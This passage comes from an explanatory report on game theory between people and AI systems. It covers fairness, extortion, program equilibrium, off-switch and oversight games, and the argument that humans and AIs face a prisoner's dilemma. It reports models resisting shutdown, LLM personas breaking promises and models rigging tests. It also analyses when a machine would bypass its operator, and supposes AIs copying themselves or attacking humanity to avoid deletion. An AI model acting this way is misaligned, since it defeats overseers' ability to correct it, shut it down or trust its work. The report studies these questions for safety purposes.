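A designer could instead have the machine take the other player's payoff into account as it learns. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of players who began with random strategies, tried small changes and kept those that served their aims. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other's by 2. When both players kept only changes that raised their own payoffs, about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation and most ended in mutual defection.

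The researchers then gave one player a fairer rule. When the two players' payoffs were close, it usually kept changes that raised their total. When the payoffs were far apart, it usually kept changes that narrowed the gap. Most pairs then ended up cooperating, even though the other player was still selfish. The fair player began to cooperate now and then because this raised the total. Because it also avoided large gaps, it moved towards cooperating only when its partner did, which made cooperation the selfish partner's best response.

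The partners in these simulations were programs that searched steadily for a higher payoff, which people may not do. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested fairness on 1,152 participants, mostly students in China. Each played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every round, so nobody could retaliate against an earlier partner. The partners were other people or GPT-4 with one of three personas. The selfish persona sought the most for itself, the cooperative persona sought the best joint result, and the fair persona balanced its own interest and the joint interest, with slightly more weight on its own. Each player sent two messages before choosing.

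Some participants knew from the start whether their partners were people or machines. In that condition:

| Partner | Did it keep its promises to cooperate? | How much people cooperated, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Fair machine | Usually | No significant difference |
| Cooperative machine | Always | Less, by about half a standard deviation |
| Selfish machine | Often not | Less, by about one standard deviation |

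The pattern was the same when participants didn't know what their partners were.

The low cooperation with the cooperative machine fits earlier evidence that people exploit machines when they face no consequences. Participants gave sharply divided answers when asked how often others had cooperated with this machine, perhaps because some expected others to return its cooperation and some expected them to exploit it. Participants expected others to cooperate most with the fair machine. How much they expected others to cooperate was the best predictor of their own cooperation.

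Participants still broke promises to the fair machine more often than promises to people, though less often than promises to the other machines. But they also reached agreements with it more often, which may be why overall cooperation was about the same.

#### Whether a machine should break promises

The researchers had not told GPT-4 to make promises or to break them. People who classified the fair machine's written reasoning found that when it broke a promise, it was usually to avoid a risk or an unequal result. Across all three personas, people cooperated most with machines that occasionally broke their promises. Based on the published coefficients, the fitted curve for cooperation peaks at about 18% of promises broken.

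This is poor evidence that breaking promises helps. The cooperative machine never broke a promise, so the rising part of the curve largely reflects the difference between two personas, which differed in more than honesty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational. An experimenter could test the effect directly by keeping the persona and messages the same and varying only how often the machine keeps its promises.

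Other experiments also suggest that a machine can win people's cooperation without breaking its word. S# usually carried out its announced plans and drew about as much cooperation as a human partner. When people could chat with GPT-5.2, it defected first in at most about 5% of games.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond to the fair machine because it will cooperate but will stop if others don't. A machine can show this honestly. In a repeated game, it can announce that it will cooperate as long as its partner does, then keep to that rule. In a single round, it can decline to promise anything if its partner seems unlikely to cooperate.

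Broken promises would harm an operator who relies on a machine without checking its work. If the accounting machine broke 18% of its promises, the operator would receive about nine sets of shoddy accounts in fifty weeks, and would have to check every set to find them. On this evidence, a designer should build the machine to withdraw cooperation openly when it has reason to, and otherwise to keep its promises.

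### Extortion and generosity

A machine can reward cooperation and still keep most of the gains. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. One use of this is *extortion*, in which a player cooperates just often enough that its partner earns the most by always cooperating, but defects often enough to earn more than the partner.

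Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested such strategies on 60 biology students in Germany. The payoffs in each round were T = €0.50, R = €0.30, P = €0.10 and S = €0.00. Each student played 60 rounds against a program, without knowing how many rounds there would be or that the partner was a program.

The strongly extortionate program defected in the first round. It cooperated with a probability of 69.2% after mutual cooperation and 53.8% after defecting while the student cooperated. It always defected after the student had defected. Against a student who always cooperated, the program would cooperate in about 64% of rounds in the long run, earning 37 cents a round while the student earned 19. The program would therefore earn 27 cents more than the 10 cents for mutual defection, and the student would earn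 9 cents more. The strategy fixes this ratio at three to one. A student who always defected would earn only 10 cents a round, less than by giving in to the extortion.

A *generous* strategy reverses the bias. It always cooperates after its partner has cooperated and sometimes cooperates after a defection. Both players get 30 cents a round if the partner always cooperates. If the partner defects, both get less than 30 cents, and the strongly generous program falls short by three times as much as its partner. A student who always defected against it would get about 22 cents, and the program would get about 7. With both programs, a student would therefore earn 8 or 9 cents more a round by always cooperating than by always defecting.

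In theory the extortionate programs should have earned the most, but the generous ones did:

| Program | Students | Program's earnings per round | Student's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | €0.192 | €0.128 |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | €0.208 | €0.165 |
| Mildly generous | 14 | €0.235 | €0.260 |
| Strongly generous | 16 | €0.237 | €0.280 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against but less than the generous programs, because students cooperated with them half as often (34.2% of rounds versus 67.7%). Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. It hardly rose with the extortionate programs, and a third of the students who played them never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

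Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal as a punishment that students were willing to pay for. Against the strongly extortionate program, cooperating 10 percentage points less cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. But students also tended to copy their partner's last move, cooperating 81% of the time after it had cooperated and 22% after it had defected. Someone who simply copies will often defect against an extortionate program without meaning to punish it.

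People may give in to an extortioner once they know it is a machine. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had 256 students play against the two strong programs with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some games lasted 60 rounds and others 500, and only some students knew their partner was a computer. When they didn't know, the generous program earned more than the extortionate one in games of either length. When they knew, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds the extortionate program averaged 2.94 a round and the generous one 2.26.

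Participants who knew they were playing a program and played 500 rounds cooperated about equally often with both programs, 68% of the time with the extortionate one and 65% with the generous one. The fixed relationship between the payoffs implies that they earned about 1.65 a round from the extortionate program and 2.75 from the generous one. The researchers suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need many rounds to discover that cooperating earns them more. Real operators know they are dealing with a machine and may use it for hundreds of jobs, so the long games are closer to their situation than the original experiment was.

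Unlike the students, operators can leave. A student who refused to give in could expect only 1 a round, and one who gave in completely could earn about 1.9. An operator who could get 2 a week from a rival machine would do better to switch. Extortion is therefore a greater danger where one firm controls the only suitable machine, or where moving the accounts elsewhere is expensive.

The incentives behind the machine matter too. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment in which people played each other. Players who behaved like extortioners came out ahead only because of a €10 bonus for competitive success, and they did not cooperate more when their partners punished them. A firm could encourage the same behaviour by rewarding its machine for getting a better deal than the customer instead of for total earnings.

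### Programs that read each other

So far the players have had to infer each other's strategies from moves and messages, but two programs could read each other's code before acting. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as its input and chooses an action. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither player can gain by replacing only their own.

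Suppose that two players in a single prisoner's dilemma both submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable even in a single round, with no later rounds to consider and no court to enforce an agreement.

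The agreement is fragile because one extra space in either program makes both defect. A sturdier program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other player's program against itself and copies that program's move. If both players submit this program, each runs the other in a chain that continues until one cooperates outright, after 20 runs on average. Every earlier program in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. A player who submits a program that always defects against this program gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2 instead of 3.

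#### Why a person breaks the symmetry

These solutions require both players to have source code that can be read. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) describes a hypothetical device that takes the source code of two AI agents, simulates them playing each other and shows both of them the result. A person has no source code to put into such a device. A machine that cooperates only with an identical program will defect against every person, and one that tries to run its partner's program can't do so when the partner is a person.

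Being able to read the machine doesn't help a person cooperate with it if the machine can't read the person. In a prisoner's dilemma, a person who reads that the machine will cooperate gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so the information gives them no reason to cooperate. The machine can't make its cooperation depend on the person's choice, because it can't predict that choice.

One-way reading is more useful in a trust game, where only the second player is tempted to defect. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. An honest assistant makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally, while a dishonest one takes all $150,000 for Bobble. If Alice can't read the assistant, she keeps the money in the bank.

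Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the assistant's code in isolation to see what it will do. In one equilibrium, Alice runs this test five times in six and otherwise trusts the assistant blindly, and Bobble makes the assistant dishonest 7% of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 from honesty, which equals the expected gain from a one-in-six chance of making $150,000 by cheating. Alice saves $7,000 by skipping the test, which equals her expected loss from a 7% chance of losing $100,000. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas both would have gained nothing if Alice had been unable to test the assistant.

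A cheaper test would make Bobble cheat less often without changing how often Alice tests. At half the price, Bobble would cheat only 3.5% of the time, and Alice would still test five times in six. If the test cost more than $20,000, this equilibrium would disappear. At any price there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away.

One-way reading can also lead to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if the person moves first. An operator who reads that the machine will copy their action does best by paying the credit in advance. The maker has no reason to install a different rule, because an operator who read that the machine always cut corners, or always worked properly, would withhold the credit.

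#### When the person can't read the machine

All this assumes that the operator can find out what the machine will do. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the assistant can't tell a test from real use, or at least can't act on the difference, but language models can often tell the difference. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) points out that an AI might also base its choice on randomness that the tester can't predict, so a test run would show only one of the things it might do.

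Even when a strategy is written as ordinary code, readers can mispredict what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and models did worse on strategies that involved chance. A language model's own behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which are far harder to interpret than a page of code.

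Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoid that problem by having language models write short programs that then play for them. Anyone can inspect such a program, even if nobody understands the model that wrote it. Similarly, an operator can let a program decide the payment, releasing the credit only if the accounts match the bank statement. Both the operator and the machine can then read the rule that decides the machine's payment. This works only for conditions that a program can check, and a machine that invents figures to make the accounts balance could still pass.

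## Machines designed to share the operator's goal

Reciprocity deters only defections that someone detects. Some researchers therefore propose changing the machine's payoffs instead of its strategy, so that it gains only when the operator does.

If both players always receive the same payoff, they cannot be in a prisoner's dilemma. When one player defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Equal payoffs make T equal to S, but a prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. A selfish operator also cannot gain at the machine's expense, as it could if the machine gave the operator's payoff only some weight. But the players can still fail to coordinate, as when the operator and machine keep their old methods although both would gain from labelled receipts. The machine may also not know what the operator wants.

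### A goal that only the operator knows

An *assistance game* makes the machine's ignorance part of the rules. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game in which a human and a robot have identical payoffs. In each round, both see the state of the world, choose actions and receive the same reward,

R(s, h, m; θ),

where s is the state, h and m are the actions of the human and the machine, and θ (theta) describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, which never changes. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it observes the human.

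The machine helps the human get what they want without taking on the same desires. For example, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself.

In one example, a person and a machine make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the machine initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

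Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. Two staples are then worth 1.02, and one of each item is worth 1. If the person makes two staples, a machine that expects people to make whatever is most valuable concludes that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the machine's. The reward includes nothing for teaching, but because the person and the machine share it, they both benefit when the person teaches and the machine learns.

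The calculation assumes that the machine interprets the person's choice as intended. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example where the machine could misinterpret it. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and only the person knows which of two shapes they are building. At one point, the next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B.

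Suppose the robot gives shape A a 20% chance, and the person, who wants A, places a block at the side. A robot that assumes people build as if they were alone expects someone building A to do this every time and someone building B to do it half the time. Its probability for A rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, so it continues building B. Placing the block on top would make the robot certain of B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, neither move stops it from building the wrong shape.

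The robot does better if it assumes that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have shown this by placing the block on top, so a block at the side suggests that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in a single round for a class of tasks in which the players can match each goal to a distinct action. A machine that shares the operator's goal and knows it is uncertain about that goal can therefore still be impossible to correct if it misreads the operator's actions.

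### Why an uncertain machine would let the operator decide

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a machine of this kind would let its operator switch it off. The machine can take an action worth U to the operator, but it doesn't know U. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the operator to either allow it or switch the machine off. Switching off is worth 0.

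Acting is worth the average of U. If the machine waits, a rational operator who knows U allows the action when U is positive and otherwise switches the machine off, so waiting is worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0. This is at least as large as both 0 and the average of U, so waiting is always at least as good as the alternatives. It is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

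For example, suppose the accounting machine has found some payments that look like duplicates and could cancel them. Cancelling is worth +10 to the operator if they are duplicates and −20 if they are genuine. The machine gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Cancelling without asking is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

If the machine waits, the operator allows the cancellation when the payments are duplicates and stops it when they are genuine, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The extra 2 is the average loss the operator prevents.

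Now suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of payment it is. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*.

Acting is better once the operator's error rate, *e*, exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. The machine's only goal is still the operator's good, but it now serves that goal better by bypassing the operator.

The more confident the machine is, the less operator error it takes to make acting better:

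| Machine's estimate of the chance of harm | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Acting is better if the operator's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 − 13*e* | 46% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the result in the last row more generally. If a machine is certain what an action is worth, waiting is optimal only if the operator is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human is fallible, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

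A machine is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites later work by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who found that a machine with a good model of a fallible person's preferences can serve that person better by not always obeying. This is dangerous when the model is bad, because the machine may be just as confident in it.

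A constant error rate is also a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the noise in their formula set to 5, the operator would wrongly stop a good cancellation 12% of the time but allow a harmful one only 2% of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 7.9, still more than acting.

Making the machine as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to this problem generally impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse.

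Questions also take up the operator's time. In the example, asking a perfectly rational operator adds 2, so a machine that counts this time as a loss should ask only if the loss is less than 2. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the original result depends on answers involving no such loss.

#### Evidence from language models

Nobody has built today's language models to play exactly this game, but Thorstad reviews evidence on whether they let people shut them down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

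Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models exactly how to comply, and none resisted. The earlier instructions may therefore not have made clear which one the operator cared about more. That would fit the theory, since clearer evidence of what the operator wants should change what the machine does. But the tasks were fairly harmless, and a model may obey a clear instruction without sharing the goal behind it.

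### Private information can make asking worse

The off-switch game assumes that the operator knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in an example about deleting files. The operator knows whether the computer runs version 1 or 2 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether its deletion code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and both players receive the same payoff from running the code:

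| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2** | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the operator can't tell which code it has. The operator's best rule is then to refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. The operator's rule stays the same, but the machine no longer misses the gain from running old code on version 1.

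If the machine could tell the operator which code it had, the operator could make the right decision every time, and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the operator more information, or the machine less, can make the machine ask less often when both play optimally.

In this example, the machine helps the operator by bypassing them. But the operator sees only that the machine ran some code without permission, which a machine pursuing a different goal might also do. Requiring machines to always ask would make it easier to tell those that share the operator's goal from those that don't, but it would lower the payoff by an average of 0.75 per job.

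### The Oversight Game

An operator who relies on a machine regularly has to keep deciding when to step in. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a repeated game. In each round, an already trained AI system proposes an action, and the machine either acts on the proposal or asks first. At the same time, the operator chooses whether to trust or oversee.

| | Operator trusts | Operator oversees |
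|---|---|---|
| **Machine acts** | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
| **Machine asks** | The proposal goes ahead | The operator can allow it, replace it or shut the machine down |

The operator can't intervene unless the machine asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would lead a machine to ask voluntarily. The off-switch game is a special case with one round, in which the operator always oversees and can only allow the action or shut the machine down.

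#### Why more autonomy need not harm the operator

Suppose the machine stops asking in one kind of situation and starts acting on its own, while the operator's strategy stays the same. Overman and Bayati prove that, under two assumptions, this change can't reduce the operator's long-run payoff if it increases the machine's.

They first assume that the game is a *potential game*. In such a game, a single quantity, Φ (phi), rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The long-run payoffs of the machine (V_M) and the operator (V_O) can then be written as

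V_M = Φ + A and V_O = Φ + B.

Φ depends on both players' strategies. A depends only on the operator's strategy, so the machine can't change it, and B depends only on the machine's.

They also assume that B doesn't fall when the machine switches from asking to acting. They call this the *ask-burden* assumption, because it excludes cases in which being asked benefits the operator in some way that Φ doesn't include.

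In the proof, A stays the same when the machine switches to acting, so any gain in the machine's payoff is an equal gain in Φ. The operator's payoff changes by the change in Φ plus the change in B. Neither change is negative, so the operator can't end up worse off. For example, if the machine gains 2 and B rises by 1 because the operator answers fewer questions, the operator gains 3.

The ask-burden assumption is essential because an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can also be a potential game. In the original accounts example, let Φ be 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if only one does and 3 if neither does. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, which matches the rise in Φ. But B falls from 3 to −2 when the machine starts cutting corners. If the operator accepts the accounts, the machine gains 2 while the operator loses 3.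 In a potential game, one function tracks both players' incentives, but a move that benefits one player can still harm the other.

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the players the same reward. A and B are then zero, and whatever benefits the machine benefits the operator by definition. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with different rewards, in which the operator can correct the machine only by shutting it down. One condition is that the proposed action must be worth at least as much to the operator as to the machine. An action worth 5 to the machine and −20 to the operator breaks that condition, so this version excludes the conflict that an operator would most want protection from.

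#### When the rewards differ slightly

A weaker guarantee holds if the rewards are only nearly the same. Suppose each player's reward in every round is within κ (kappa) of a shared reward. Each player's long-run total is then within κ/(1 − δ) of the shared total, where δ is the continuation probability. (Overman and Bayati discount later rewards instead, which has the same effect.) Comparing asking with acting uses this margin twice for each player, so a change that benefits the machine can cost the operator at most

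4κ/(1 − δ).

If κ is 0.1 and a weekly job has a 98% chance of continuing each week, the guarantee allows a total loss of up to 20, or 0.4 a week over an average of fifty weeks. If the chance of continuing is 80%, the limit is only 2. A longer relationship makes it easier for grim trigger to deter defection, but it also increases the total loss that the guarantee allows.

Overman and Bayati also consider an operator and a machine whose long-run totals never differ by more than a fixed amount. If that amount is 3, the operator is certain to gain when the machine switches to acting only if the machine gains more than 6 from the switch.

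### Tests with programs in both roles

Overman and Bayati tested the game without human participants. In the first test, a program learned to reach a goal on a grid by following dirt paths. They then put lava in three places on the program's usual route.

Two more programs learned their roles, one when to ask and the other when to oversee. Both received the same reward, which deducted 50 for entering lava, 0.1 for asking, 0.1 for overseeing and 0.05 for each step. If the machine asked and the overseer stepped in, the system chose a random move that avoided lava. The overseer could therefore prevent immediate danger without knowing the way to the goal.

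Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The rate at which the two programs asked and oversaw fell from about 50% to 28.2%. The programs were already intervening about half the time at the start, so the initial 15% isn't the violation rate without oversight.

Overman and Bayati also tried unequal penalties, 0.05 for the machine when it asked and 0.5 for the overseer when it stepped in. The programs still learned to avoid all the lava. The machine asked in about 40% of steps and the overseer chose to oversee in about 32%.

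The other test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email or payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. but doesn't say exactly which emails count as invitations or when access should end. For each of these two decisions, acting without oversight has a 75% or 80% chance of a 40-point penalty. Asking and overseeing each lose 3 points, and completing the task earns up to 30. The average score is −32 for never asking, about −18 for always asking and overseeing, and about +21 for doing so only for the two risky decisions.

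Overman and Bayati trained one copy of a language model to play the assistant and another to play the human overseer. They used 114 scenarios for training and 30 for testing. After training, the copies behaved as follows:

| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asked | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| Overseer chose to oversee | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The rates of asking and overseeing were both already about 85% at risky steps when training began, compared with 40% to 50% at safe steps. The models therefore changed mainly by no longer asking and overseeing when there was no need.

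The tests support the claim that two learners with the same or nearly the same goal can coordinate without discussing it. They are much weaker evidence about real operators. In the tool-use test, oversight always led to a safe next step, whereas a person might misunderstand a request or approve it without reading it. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, had decided which steps were risky and how likely harm was. Because the experimenters gave both players a shared penalty for unsafe actions, neither player could gain from causing harm.

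### When the operator ignores a warning

In the original Oversight Game, neither player has private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) extends it to cases where the machine knows more about the danger and the operator knows more about the goal. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf, and its sensors detect damage to the shelf that the operator can't see.

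For this operator, retrieving the item is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. Before the robot asks, the operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is damaged, so the retrieval seems to be worth

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

An operator who doesn't treat the robot's question as a warning will let the robot continue. The robot can predict this, and asking lowers its payoff by 100, so it doesn't ask. It then brings down the stack, even though it has the same payoff as the operator.

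The problem disappears if both know that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged. The operator then infers from the question that the retrieval is worth −840 and stops it. The robot doesn't know how much the operator minds damage, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that the operator would want to stop is more than about 12% (100/840).

Repetition can correct the misunderstanding, but only an understanding reached in advance prevents the first accident. If the robot's retrievals remain dangerous, each has a 90% chance of toppling a stack or dropping an item. Neither ever happens when the shelf is sound, so the operator would usually learn of the danger after one accident. The robot could also keep asking until the operator takes the questions seriously. But Tong assumes that this operator reacts to a question only from the next round, so the first dangerous retrieval still goes ahead.

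Tong concludes that designers should make a machine's questions credible, for example by keeping them rare enough to be informative. If a machine asks about every routine entry, its operator learns to approve requests without thinking and may then approve a dangerous one.

### Whether designers can supply the shared goal

All these results depend on the machine having the right goal, or at least the right range of possible goals. The models that learned to rig programming tests illustrate that designers don't know how to ensure this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an employee has desires of their own, whereas a machine's goal differs from its operator's only because nobody can write the operator's goal down correctly. If training can also give a machine a goal that nobody chose, describing the operator's goal better won't be enough to make the two goals match.

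*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single error can remove a machine's reason to obey. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so that the machine values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty machine therefore rates both outcomes of the risky action above the safe action, so it ignores any instruction to choose the safe action or shut down.

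The faulty machine causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. This is more than anyone could gain from the game, since the best possible outcome is worth 2. The machine is still uncertain which outcome it faces, but this doesn't help because it has the wrong value for one of them.

Carey suggests a shutdown command that the machine must obey whatever it believes about the operator's goal. Designers would then need to verify only one small piece of code. In the example, an operator gets an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action, and then a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one. But the protection fails if the machine can take a route that avoids the point where the operator could shut it down, because the faulty machine takes that route.

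Overman and Bayati address the problem of instilling a goal by designing only the interface. They leave the trained AI system unchanged and treat their assumptions as "specifications for the oversight interface". To define the shared reward, a designer needs only a list of unsafe actions, a penalty for taking them, and the costs of asking and overseeing. The designer doesn't need to know everything the operator wants or what goal the AI system learned in training.

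This makes the task smaller, but the hardest part may remain, because something still has to recognise the unsafe actions on the list, such as inventing figures. If an ordinary program can apply the rule, such as a ban on payments above $1,000 without approval, it can block the payment, and the machine doesn't need to share the goal. Otherwise, the operator depends on the machine to recognise the risk and ask.

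The part of the machine that decides whether to ask also has to pursue the shared reward. In the tool-use test, Overman and Bayati trained a language model to do this, but such training can produce unintended goals. A designer could give the decision to a separate model, but that model might have to rely on the machine's description of its next action. Overman and Bayati intend their game mainly for operators who trust the machine too much or have too many decisions to check. They present it as a complement to methods for controlling machines that deliberately evade oversight.

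*The Veto Variable* describes another proposal, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that doesn't require the machine to be uncertain about its goal. Thornley would design a machine with no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, so that it has no reason to resist shutdown. An operator who discovered that such a machine had invented figures could switch it off, but the design wouldn't prevent it from inventing them before then.

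## The argument that humans and powerful AIs face a prisoner's dilemma

If designers can't reliably give a machine its operator's goal, some machines will have goals that conflict with what people want. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AIs that, unlike an ordinary accounting program, are capable enough to resist being switched off. They argue that under current law, humanity and these AIs would each do best by trying to destroy the other, and that people could avoid this by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue.

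### What the argument assumes

The AIs have goals that at least partly conflict with ours. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%, so the company has a reason to delete or retrain the AI. The AI has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve anything once it is deleted. Salib and Goldstein expect such mismatches because training instils goals only indirectly. In one experiment, an AI learned to gather apples and to pick up shields against monsters, then kept picking up shields where there were no monsters.

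The AIs also reason strategically, meaning they predict what others will do and plan accordingly. For example, an AI that foresaw a shutdown might copy itself to other computers first.

Finally, the AIs are moderately powerful. People can reliably control a low-power AI, such as GPT-4, whatever its goals. A high-power AI could defeat humanity with little risk or loss, so it would not need to bargain. A moderately powerful AI might win a conflict but could also lose a great deal.

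Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as one player and the AIs as the other. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by humans means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. An attacker aims to disempower the other side permanently, because a weakened opponent could recover and strike back. For example, an AI that killed only the executive who ordered its shutdown would then face opposition from everyone else.

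Under current law, an AI is its owner's property, so the owner can alter or delete it at will, and the police and courts would side with the owner if the AI resisted. The owner gets most of the benefit of deleting it, but everyone shares the danger of retaliation.

The payoffs are as follows, with humanity's first:

| | AIs hold back | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
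| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides, because a side that attacks gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. These payoffs are based on the assumptions that attacking is better than having to defend, and that war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over.

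Legal penalties would not deter these AIs. An AI that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose.

### Why repetition alone doesn't help

The payoffs are those of the accounts example multiplied by a thousand, and in that example repetition was enough to support cooperation. Suppose the payoffs are yearly. The grim-trigger condition then requires a continuation probability of only

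(5,000 − 3,000)/(5,000 − 1,000) = 0.5,

which seems easy to meet if the two sides expect to share a planet for centuries. But the condition assumes that a player who defects gets 5,000 once and then 1,000 a year, because the victim retaliates. A successful attack removes the player who would have retaliated. The attacker goes on getting 5,000 a year instead of 3,000, so attacking is better at any continuation probability. This calculation is the report's own.

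A contract not to attack would not help either, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the contract and perhaps nobody left to bring a case.

### Peace through many small trades

Courts can, however, enforce ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Without enforcement, this trade is a small prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because whoever receives something first can refuse to give anything in return. Salib and Goldstein suppose that if the cheated side can sue, each side ends up with 2 after damages and legal costs. Both therefore prefer to keep the contract and get 3.

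An AI needs property rights and the right to sue, as well as the right to make contracts. If it had no property rights, its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. If it couldn't sue people for damaging it, people could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because these rights could make AIs more dangerous.

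Each trade is worth far less than a successful attack, but the two sides can trade again and again. After 1,667 trades worth 3 each, both have more than 5,000. The game becomes:

| | AIs trade | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trade** | More than 5,000 each | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

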